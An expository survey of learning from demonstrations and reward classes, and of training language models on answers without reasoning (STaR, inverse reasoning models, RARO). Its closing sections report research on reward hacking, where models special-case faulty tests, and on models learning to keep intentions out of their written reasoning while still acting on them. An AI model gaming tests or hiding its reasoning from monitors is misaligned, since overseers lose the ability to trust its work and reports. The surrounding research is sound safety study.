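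A small policy class $\Pi$ always yields a small class of reward functions. Each policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ defines an artificial reward function that gives 1 to any answer $\pi$ might give and 0 to every other answer, so there are at most $|\Pi|$ of these functions. If the demonstrator is optimal, every answer that scores 1 under its artificial reward is also a best answer under the true reward. A learner that scores 1 under the demonstrator's artificial reward on 99% of questions therefore gives a best answer on at least 99%. Any method that works for small reward classes thus also works for small classes of optimal demonstrators, with the same amount of data.

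The converse fails because many different students can get full marks under the same marking scheme. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each. A student might use one, two or all three of the correct answers to a question, which gives seven possibilities per question. Even if students use their chosen answers equally often, there are $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, different optimal policies. If they can favour some correct answers over others, there are infinitely many.

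### How maximum likelihood can fail

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning. It picks the policy in a class $\Pi$ that makes the demonstrations most likely, and it works well when $\Pi$ is small and contains the demonstrator's policy. A learner given only a reward class must first choose which policies to consider.

A maximum likelihood learner could consider every policy that always answers correctly under some scheme in $\mathcal{R}$. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. A strict scheme accepts only 0, a lenient one accepts both, and the strict one is the true scheme. Every recorded answer is 0, which fits both schemes. The likelihood depends only on the recorded questions, so a policy that answers 0 to those and 1 to all others has the highest possible likelihood. If nearly all later questions are new, this policy is nearly always wrong. A policy that always answers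 0 has the same likelihood and is always right, so maximum likelihood gives no way to choose between the two.

The learner could instead consider one policy per scheme, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that the scheme accepts. Maximum likelihood can then single out the wrong scheme. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true scheme accepts answer A and ten others, a rival scheme accepts answer A and the remaining nine, and the demonstrator always gives answer A. The rival scheme's policy gives answer A with probability 1/10, and the true scheme's policy gives it with probability 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the rival, whose policy is right only 10% of the time. More data does not change this, and with more possible answers the accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero. The learner could have been right every time by repeating answer A.

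Neither example resembles a real language model, which uses the same parameters to answer different questions. The examples show that a small reward class doesn't guarantee that supervised fine-tuning works, but they don't show that it fails in practice.

### A learner that weighs the marking schemes

Joshi and colleagues' own learner keeps a weight for every scheme in $\mathcal{R}$. For example, $\mathcal{R}$ might contain four schemes for a mathematics exam in which a student can give a bare answer or an answer with working. The strict scheme always requires working. The other three accept either form in most subjects, but one accepts only bare answers in arithmetic, one in algebra and one in geometry. The strict scheme is the true one, so the demonstrator always shows working.

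The learner answers one question from each subject in turn, seeing the demonstrator's answer after each. A simple approach is to discard every scheme that rejects a demonstrated answer and give the answer that most of the remaining schemes accept. For the arithmetic question, three schemes accept each form. If the learner settles ties in favour of the shorter answer, it gives a bare answer and is wrong. The demonstration rules out the arithmetic scheme, which leaves two schemes for each form in algebra, and the learner is wrong again. In geometry, one remaining scheme accepts each form, and the learner makes its third mistake.

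This majority rule makes at most $|\mathcal{R}|-1$ mistakes. If all the remaining schemes accept some common answer, the learner gives such an answer and is right. Otherwise, any demonstration rules out at least one scheme. But in some classes the rule makes about $|\mathcal{R}|/2$ mistakes, which is too many to be useful for a class of a million schemes.

The improved learner starts every scheme with a weight of 1 and gives the answer with the greatest total weight behind it. When it sees the demonstrator's answer, it updates each scheme as follows:

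- If the scheme rejects the demonstrator's answer, its weight becomes 0.
- If the scheme accepts both answers, its weight stays the same.
- If the scheme accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.

| Scheme | At the start | After arithmetic | After algebra | After geometry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always requires working | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bare answers in arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
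| Bare answers in algebra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare answers in geometry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner still gets the arithmetic question wrong, since the weights are tied at 3. But the strict scheme's weight then doubles, so in algebra an answer with working has a weight of 3 and a bare answer has a weight of 2. In geometry the weights are 2 and 1. The learner therefore gets the algebra and geometry questions right.

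Doubling may look reckless, because the learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong. It is safe because the total weight can't grow. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the schemes that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as the schemes that accept only the demonstrator's. Zeroing the former removes at least as much weight as doubling the latter adds. The total therefore never exceeds its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true scheme always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles with each of the learner's mistakes. After $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which gives

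$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million schemes, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it gets.

To turn this into a policy for new questions, the learner goes through its $m$ recorded questions once and saves the policy it was using at each one. It then answers each new question with a saved policy picked at random. Averaged over possible training sets, the error rate is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|/m$, so with a million schemes, 2,000 examples bring it down to about 1%. Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound of the same order, $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, that holds with high probability. This bound doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct. The demonstrator may choose its answers based on earlier ones, as long as all its answers are correct and the questions are independent.

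The learner may never find out which scheme is true. In the example with answers 0 and 1, every demonstration fits both the strict and the lenient scheme, and the learner answers 0, which satisfies both.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

A demonstrator that isn't optimal sometimes gives answers that the true scheme marks down, so the learner can't discard a scheme for rejecting one of them. Joshi and colleagues' general version multiplies each weight by

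$$(1+\gamma)^{\,r(x,*) - r(x,\hat y)}\,(1-\gamma)^{\,r(x,*) - r(x,y)},$$

where $\hat y$ is the learner's answer, $y$ is the demonstrator's, and $r(x,*)$ is the best possible score on the question. The number $\gamma$, which here is a step size and not a discount factor, controls how strongly the learner reacts. Setting it to 1 gives back the doubling and zeroing.

If the demonstrator's value is $\Delta$ below the best possible, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most the order of

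$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}.$$

For an optimal demonstrator, only the second term remains, and reducing the shortfall tenfold takes ten times as much data. Otherwise, the square-root term eventually dominates, and the same reduction takes a hundred times as much data.

### The debt to an older game

The method closely resembles the one in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). That paper describes a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses how much each known feature counts towards the reward, trying to make the apprentice look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice compares worst, then finds the best policy for the new weights.

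The algorithm applies to questions and answers if each reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ is treated as one feature. Joshi and colleagues calculate that it would then give a shortfall on the order of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{R}|/m}$. Their learner makes only one pass through the data and improves the rate to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$ when the demonstrator is optimal.

Syed and Schapire also show that an apprentice can beat the expert if it knows which features are good and which are bad. For example, after someone repairs the path, the noisily rational courier who values only punctuality still crosses the flower bed on 46% of mornings. An apprentice that takes the repaired path every day is on time more often and tramples no flowers, so it does better than the courier however the reward weights punctuality and flowers. An apprentice that matched the courier's averages would copy the courier's faults.

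### Giving several answers

A programmer can run several suggested programs and keep one that works. Researchers often score language models similarly, with a measure called *pass@k* that counts only the best of a model's $k$ answers. Chakraborty and Ma show that learning from an imperfect demonstrator is much easier under this measure.

Their explanation uses one question with two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$, and the learner may score at most $\varepsilon$ less than that. A learner that picks an answer at random scores 1/2, which is too low, so it must work out which answer the demonstrator favours. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it must tell a demonstrator that says $a$ 52% of the time from one that says $a$ 48% of the time. It takes 2,500 demonstrations before either percentage is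 two standard errors from an even split. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it takes 250,000. In general, the number of demonstrations needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

A learner that may give two answers gives both and is always right, without any demonstrations. With many questions and reward functions, it still needs data to decide which answers to include, but it no longer has to detect small biases. Chakraborty and Ma prove that for a class of $N$ reward functions and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is on the order of

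$$\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for one answer}, \qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\log N}{\log k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right) \ \text{ for } k \ge 2 \text{ answers}.$$

The rate for several answers holds however bad the demonstrator is. Part of the gain comes from an easier test, since the best of the learner's answers is compared with a single answer from the demonstrator. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a demonstrator given two independent tries would get at least one right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for a single try.

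Extra answers bring diminishing returns. Going from two answers to four halves the $\log N$ part, but halving it again takes 16. Joshi and colleagues found this logarithmic saving for optimal demonstrators, and Chakraborty and Ma extend it to all demonstrators.

The learner picks its answers greedily. When answers are either right or wrong, it first picks the answer that satisfies the schemes with the most total weight, then repeatedly adds the answer that satisfies the most weight among the schemes not yet satisfied. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, it multiplies the weight of each scheme that only the demonstrator satisfied by $1 + k/4$, and the weight of each scheme that only the learner satisfied by 3/4. It never sets a weight to zero, because the demonstrator may be wrong.

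The learner can make such a large increase because it preferred each of its $k$ answers to the demonstrator's. Each answer therefore satisfies schemes that were not satisfied by its earlier answers or by the demonstrator's, and these weigh at least as much as all the schemes that only the demonstrator satisfied. Over all $k$ answers, the schemes that only the learner satisfied weigh at least $k$ times as much as those that only the demonstrator satisfied. Removing a quarter of the larger weight offsets adding $k/4$ times the smaller one, so the total again never grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the learner splits each reward function into a series of pass marks and treats each pass mark as a separate scheme.

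### Doing well under every reward function

So far, one unknown reward function has decided the learner's score. If several seem like reasonable descriptions of what people want, a developer may want a single policy that matches the demonstrator under all of them. Chakraborty and Ma call this *robust evaluation*. The same learner still needs a number of demonstrations that grows only like $1/\varepsilon$, but the saving from larger $k$ can disappear. The requirement becomes

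$$\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A training set can be misleading about any of the $N$ reward functions. To keep the total risk below $\delta$, the proof that the learner succeeds allows each one a risk of only $\delta/N$, which adds a $\log N$ term that extra answers don't reduce. Chakraborty and Ma construct classes where no learner can avoid this term when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/k$, so it isn't just a weakness of the proof. For a million reward functions and a 5% risk of failure, ignoring constant factors, the expression in brackets for standard evaluation is about 8 with 16 answers and 5.5 with 256. For robust evaluation, it is about 17 in both cases.

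The problem becomes trivial if the demonstrator is optimal under every reward function in the class. Each question then has an answer that is best under all of them, and a learner that knows the class can find it without demonstrations by adding up each answer's scores and choosing the highest total.

### Infinite classes

The bounds above give no guarantee for infinite reward classes, where $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is infinite. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) replaces the logarithm with the number of mistakes that an adversary could force on the best possible learner. This number is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ for a finite class and can be finite for an infinite one. When it is finite and the demonstrator is always correct, the amount of data needed grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon$, as before.

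Other infinite classes are much harder. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where every question has the possible answers 1, 2 and 3. All but one of the schemes accept 1 and either 2 or 3, and the choice between 2 and 3 can vary across questions in any pattern. The exceptional scheme accepts 2 and 3 but never 1. A learner that could ask once whether 1 is correct could answer every later question correctly. But if the demonstrator never answers 1, the learner sees only 2s and 3s, which fit the exceptional scheme and many of the others. Answering 1 is always wrong under the exceptional scheme, and guessing between 2 and 3 is often wrong under the others. With infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough.

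Even a learnable class can require many demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if no question has more than $\ell$ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed can grow like $1/\varepsilon^\ell$, for classes where roughly $1/\varepsilon$ examples would be enough if each showed all the correct answers. With $\ell = 3$, reducing the error $\varepsilon$ tenfold could take a thousand times as many demonstrations.

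*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner less information to start with. The learner has a class of rules that each produce one answer per question, and the paper assumes that an unknown subset of these rules determines which answers are acceptable. Seeing the answer 0 then doesn't rule out a rule that gives 1, because both may be acceptable. Shao and colleagues therefore keep track of subsets of rules instead of single rules. Their simplest bound for ten rules is 637 mistakes. Applying Joshi and colleagues' weights, with each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the ten rules treated as a marking scheme, lowers the bound to at most 9 mistakes.

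### What the guarantees require and leave out

All these learners need to know the reward class in advance, and most of the guarantees assume that it contains the true reward function. Pour and colleagues show what can happen when it doesn't, using one question that comes up repeatedly and has three possible answers. The class contains three schemes, each of which accepts a different pair of answers. In reality, one answer is the only correct one a third of the time, and the other two are both correct the rest of the time. The demonstrator picks so that all three answers appear equally often. The learner can't tell which answer is the odd one out, so in the worst case it can do no better than choose at random, and it is wrong 4/9 of the time. The best scheme in the class misdescribes the correct answers only 1/3 of the time. The gap of 1/9 remains however long the learner watches. If someone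 also told the learner whether each of its own answers was correct, the average gap would shrink towards zero.

Computation is an even greater obstacle. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of $|\mathcal{R}|$, but a direct implementation stores a weight for every reward function. A class with only ten adjustable numbers of 32 bits each has $2^{320}$ members, or about $10^{96}$. The learner must also search all possible answers for the one with the greatest total weight. Joshi and colleagues hope for practical approximations, but it is an open question whether these would keep the guarantees. It is also unclear which reward class to use for a language model, since pretraining produces a policy and not a set of reward functions.

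With pass@k, somebody also has to pick the best answer. Running a program against tests may be enough, but an unreliable checker would lose some of the gain, and Chakraborty and Ma don't calculate how much.

None of these methods recovers the demonstrator's style or how often it gives each answer. Joshi and colleagues prove that recovering these can be impossible even when scoring well is easy. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner gets full marks with no data, but no finite number of examples will show how a particular demonstrator would answer new questions. A company that wants replies in its house style would have to include style in the reward function.

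## Language models trained on answers without the reasoning

Many datasets pair questions with correct answers but leave out the reasoning. The guarantees for learning from correct answers assume each answer is a single action, so they don't cover a language model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. Such a model has to find reasoning that leads to the right answer without any examples of it in the data.

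### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its answer and $z$ the chain of thought. A model with parameters $\theta$ writes $z$ first and then $y$, so it gives the answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone would maximise the logarithm of this sum, which has a term for every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{3000}$ possible chains of 600 tokens. The model can estimate the sum by sampling a few chains and averaging the probability it gives to $y$ after each one, but if only one chain in 10,000 leads to $y$, most samples contain nothing to learn from.

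The gradient shows what the learner needs instead:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big].$$

Shah and colleagues' robot used the same identity when it averaged over the pasts that could have left a vase intact. Here the average is over the reasoning the model probably used, given that it reached $y$. Sampling from that distribution is again hard, because its normalising constant is the sum that nobody can compute.

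This average also includes reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Suppose a model uses a sound method on 10% of attempts and is then right 90% of the time. On the other attempts it guesses, and is right 10% of the time. It answers correctly with probability $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$, so half of its correct answers are guesses. If the model is trained to copy its correct attempts, it uses the sound method 50% of the time after one round and 90% after two. If guesses were right half the time, as with a yes-or-no question, it would use the sound method only about 26% of the time after two rounds.

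### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the answer

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) samples chains of reasoning from a language model, keeps those that end in the known answer, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. This is success conditioning, where success means matching the answer key. When the model can't solve a problem, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it, a step called *rationalization*. TRICE (2023) explicitly treats the reasoning as a hidden variable and uses a slower sampling method that keeps a memory of earlier chains.

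Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers later became the standard approach. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question. Methods that copy successful attempts also learn nothing from it, because there are none to copy.

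### A model that reasons backwards from the answer

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) fills this gap with a second language model, the *inverse model*. Given a question and its answer, this model generates the reasoning between them, much as Lindner and colleagues' inverse policy proposed the action that led to an observed state. It approximates the distribution $\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y)$ in the gradient formula.

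The inverse model is trained on the original model's own attempts. When trained only to reproduce reasoning from correct attempts, it performed badly and tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning is much longer. Korman therefore added a contrastive term like the one Sarangi and Sinha study. This term penalises the inverse model unless it gives reasoning from correct attempts an average log-probability per token at least 1 higher than it gives reasoning from incorrect attempts at the same question.

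For each new question and answer, the inverse model then writes one chain of thought. Korman keeps the chain only if the original model, given the question and that chain, produces the correct answer. The original model trains on the kept chains, usually mixed with its own correct attempts. After training, it works without the inverse model.

The experiments used a small model (0.6 billion parameters) that had already stopped improving under GRPO. One task was Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows the share of hard Countdown problems solved within a given number of tries. A problem counts as hard if the starting model solved it at most a quarter of the time.

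| Further training on 40,000 new problems | 1 try | 8 tries | 32 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Copying the model's own correct attempts | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| More GRPO | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 75% of chains from the inverse model | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

More GRPO training was best when the model had a single try at each problem, but the inverse model helped more when several tries were allowed. This is plausible, because a newly learned solution may still be unlikely on any one try. The original model failed all 32 attempts on 17% of the new problems, and the inverse model found usable reasoning for 30% of these.

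Results were weaker on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of hard problems solved at the first try rose from 0.07 to 0.15, but training the model to copy its own successes raised it to 0.13. Training only on chains from the inverse model reduced accuracy on all problems from 0.82 to 0.76. Korman's explanation is that a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which shows most of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. The method therefore helps most when the answer already contains much of the missing reasoning.

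The inverse model probably does more than write the answer into its reasoning, although that alone would make the consistency check easy to pass. If it had done only that, the original model would have gained little on test problems, where it has no answer to copy.

The inverse model can also choose between candidate answers by scoring how likely each chain of thought is given the answer it led to. On Countdown problems where 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, it picked a right one 97% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Picking the attempt with the shortest reasoning was right 87% of the time, so part of the gain doesn't require a second model. On GSM8K, the inverse model and the majority vote were about equal overall, but when most attempts were wrong, the inverse model was right 38% of the time and the vote 19%.

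### A critic that compares answers

Both STaR and the inverse model require a way to check whether an answer is correct, but no answer key can do this for a poem or an essay. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a model from expert answers alone by having it compete against a critic.

Their method, RARO, avoids the sum over reasoning by learning a reward $r_\phi(x,y)$ for answers. If a policy maximises this reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it gives each answer with a probability proportional to

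$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how costly it is to move away from the reference. The gradient of the expert answers' log-likelihood with respect to $\phi$ is then

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same difference between demonstrator and learner. The reward depends only on the answer, so the chain of thought no longer appears in the formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then improve the reasoning.

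RARO's critic sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. If it judged one answer at a time, like GAIL's classifier, the policy's reward would become random as its answers approached the expert's. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and a smaller amount for a tie. If a tie earns 0.55, the critic does best to declare one whenever its best guess is less than 55% likely to be right. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and also gets some reward for a tie. The same language model serves as both policy and critic, and the critic keeps training on old answers so that it doesn't forget earlier mistakes.

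These are the results in percent. The model had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other tasks. DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the expert's.

| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
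| Fine-tuning with reasoning added afterwards | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Reward for making the expert answer more probable | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

The method in the fourth row addresses the hidden-variable problem most directly. The model samples a chain $z$ and receives a reward of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, or a close variant, where $y$ is the expert answer. The average of this log-probability over sampled chains is never more than the log-likelihood that fine-tuning would maximise. Performance on Countdown hardly changed. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model's reasoning was too poor to make the reward informative.

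RARO also benefits more from longer reasoning than the fine-tuned model does. Its Countdown accuracy rose from 33% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61% with 4,096, even though the model that scored 61% was trained with a limit of 2,048. The fine-tuned model stayed at about 41%.

The mathematics results are a weaker test of learning without a checker than they appear. The critic is given the expert's answer along with the model's, so when a problem has one correct answer, it can do well by checking whether the two match. Poetry is closer to the intended use, and RARO's lead is large there, but GPT-5's judgments of the poems may differ from those of human readers.

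When Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time, using the smallest model on DeepMath, accuracy fell from 41.3% to between 35.4% and 39.4%. The standard errors are about 1.9 points, so there is reasonably good evidence that the critic's own reasoning and its practice on old answers help, but weak evidence that sharing one model between the two roles does.

### How much one label for the whole attempt costs

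An answer key gives the learner one label for a chain of many steps. Whether scoring every step works better depends on where the scores come from, and learned scores can be too noisy to help. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned a reward from experts' full reasoning and placed it at the end of a chain, at intervals or on every token. The reward at the end worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and task. For one model on GSM8K, it gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for a reward on every token.

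Accurate step labels save data when they are available. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* considers a fixed record of attempts with $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and one label per attempt whose average equals the total. If the record covers the best policy's behaviour well, a learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best total, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the function classes. The corresponding lower bound for step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

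To see where the extra cost comes from, suppose a calculation has $H$ steps with two options at each, and nobody knows which is better. The better option is worth $(1+\Delta)/2$ on average and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$. The record contains attempts that picked options at random, and each attempt gets either full marks or none. If $k$ of its options were the worse ones, it gets full marks with probability

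$$\frac12 + \frac{\Delta}{2} - \frac{\Delta k}{H}.$$

With ten steps and $\Delta = 0.2$, this probability falls from 0.6 when every option is right to 0.4 when every option is wrong. To find the better option at step 3, the learner compares the attempts that took each option. Those that took the better one get full marks 51% of the time, and the others 49%. This gap reaches two standard errors after about 10,000 attempts. If someone marked step 3 separately, the learner would compare 60% with 40% and need only about 100 attempts.

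In general, one option shifts the label's probability by $\Delta/H$, so detecting it takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ attempts. The options together are worth $H\Delta$, so the hardest case for a permitted loss of $\varepsilon$ has $\Delta$ near $\varepsilon/H$ and takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. The dynamics are trivial and the record covers both options equally, so all the difficulty comes from combining many marks into one. Step labels would need only about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts in this problem. The general lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ comes from harder problems.

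The paper's own algorithm reaches the $H^4$ rate by fitting a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the labels. It then judges each policy cautiously, giving weight to explanations of the data under which the policy performs poorly. If people only say which of two attempts they prefer, the same rate holds up to constants that describe how noisy their choices are. These constants in the bound can be large because they grow exponentially with the range of possible total rewards.

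A single mistake often matters more in a mathematics answer than in a sum, because it can make the whole answer wrong. The exponential lower bound mentioned earlier applies to labels that record only whether every step succeeded. With 20 steps, guaranteeing an expected loss below 1/8 takes at least 262,144 attempts. Choosing randomly between two options at each step would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. But a language model doesn't start from random choices. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, about 36% of its attempts succeed, and answer labels are informative. They are much less useful on problems the model almost never solves, which is where Korman's inverse model was meant to help.

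A learner that gathers its own attempts can often manage with outcome labels too. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure a problem's difficulty by its *coverability*, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. This number is small if, at each step, a single distribution over states and actions covers what every policy under consideration might do there. Their algorithm needs on the order of

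$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where $d$ measures the size of the classes of reward and value functions. This is only about a factor of $H$ more than a known method needs with step labels. The exponent isn't comparable with the $H^4$ above, because this bound scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1.

The learner has to estimate rewards and values together. If it first fits a reward model and then uses that model to guide exploration, an early mistake in the model can prevent the learner from collecting the data that would correct it. The problem is simpler when the dynamics are deterministic, as in text generation by a language model. The reward for a step is then the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so the sum of these differences predicts the label, and the learner needs no separate reward model.

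But outcome labels can still require exponentially more attempts than step labels. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps and known dynamics, where the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With step labels, on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough. With outcome labels, the number needed even to get within 0.1 of the best value grows exponentially in $d$. The number of attempts needed with outcome labels therefore depends on more than the length of the chain of thought. It also depends on how the rewards for different steps combine and whether the learner's attempts can cover the possibilities.

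### Correct answers without useful reasoning

Answer labels may not constrain a model's reasoning, even with unlimited data. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on correct answers makes a model's written reasoning affect its answer, and whether another reader could use that reasoning to check the answer.

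To measure the effect on the answer, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and made the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it then gives its eventual answer, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Their score, *causal importance of reasoning*, is

$$\frac1T \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. The score is zero if the model is as sure of its answer before reasoning as afterwards. To measure whether the reasoning can be checked, they removed the answer from it and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer with and without seeing the question. The reasoning counts as *sufficient* if the two results agree. This is a lenient test, since the results could agree and both be wrong.

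Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. On a task about transforming a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

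The likely reason is that the model didn't need its reasoning. Yu and colleagues also trained a version to answer immediately. The version that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than this one on tasks where both measures had ended up low, but 18 points more accurate where at least one measure was high. So low scores don't always mean that training has damaged something useful, but they do mean that the text isn't a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.

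On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency were both close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's reasoning, without the answers, before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. With enough examples, accuracy also rose from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63. Training on a few dozen examples of reasoning can therefore raise both measures when training on many more answers does not.

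Adding either measure to the reward also worked, without any recorded reasoning, and left accuracy about the same. Because the model could raise its sufficiency score by restating the question in its reasoning, a stricter test removed such restatements, and it still showed gains. The extra rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do, since they carry no information about how to solve those tasks.

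### A hacker trained on honest answers

A model's reasoning can also contain bad habits that don't appear in its answers. One such habit is *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how success is measured instead of doing the task. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tried to produce reward hacking by training a model on examples that contained no hacks.

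Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. When told to pass the tests even if this required special cases, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on only the honest solutions, with the instruction removed. On new problems from the same source, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in during training, the same kind of honest solutions reduced hacking, as one would expect.

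The difference probably lies in the reasoning. Half of the reasoning chains in the training data mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, although the model then wrote an honest solution. With the instruction gone, training taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked. Hidden quirks that spread between models of the same family weren't the only cause, because the data also affected other models. Hacking rose in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked a lot before training, and their hacking fell, but by less than when the instruction was kept.

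Some readers objected that the filter, which used a language model as judge, might have missed some hacks. This would matter because Wang (2026) found, in a test environment called Countdown-Code, that models can learn to hack from fine-tuning data even when only a small fraction of the examples contain hacks. But Azarbal searched the dataset of 146 examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

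Another reader suspected that filtering had left mainly problems that are hard to hack, so the model could only talk about hacking them. But the researchers had sampled ten solutions to each problem, which often gave them an honest one even where hacks were common, so the difficulty of the remaining problems explains at most part of the result. A more serious gap is that they didn't train a model on the same solutions with the reasoning removed, which would show directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

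Unlike ordinary training, the experiment changed the instructions between when the model wrote an answer and when it learned from it. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. But their result shows that training can reinforce something unwanted in how a model reaches its answers, even when every answer is labelled correctly.

*Recontextualization*, a proposed remedy described by Azarbal and others, reverses the experiment's setup. The model writes its answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour and is then trained on them under more permissive instructions. It learns to behave well even when its instructions allow misbehaviour.

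Developers could also penalise suspicious intentions in the reasoning directly. Many safety researchers oppose this because a model may learn to leave the intention out of its text and still act on it. Yu and colleagues' extra rewards also affect what the model writes, but they favour clarity and influence rather than the absence of suspicious intentions. These rewards wouldn't prevent hacking by themselves, since a model could score well on both measures while openly working out how to fool a test and then doing so.
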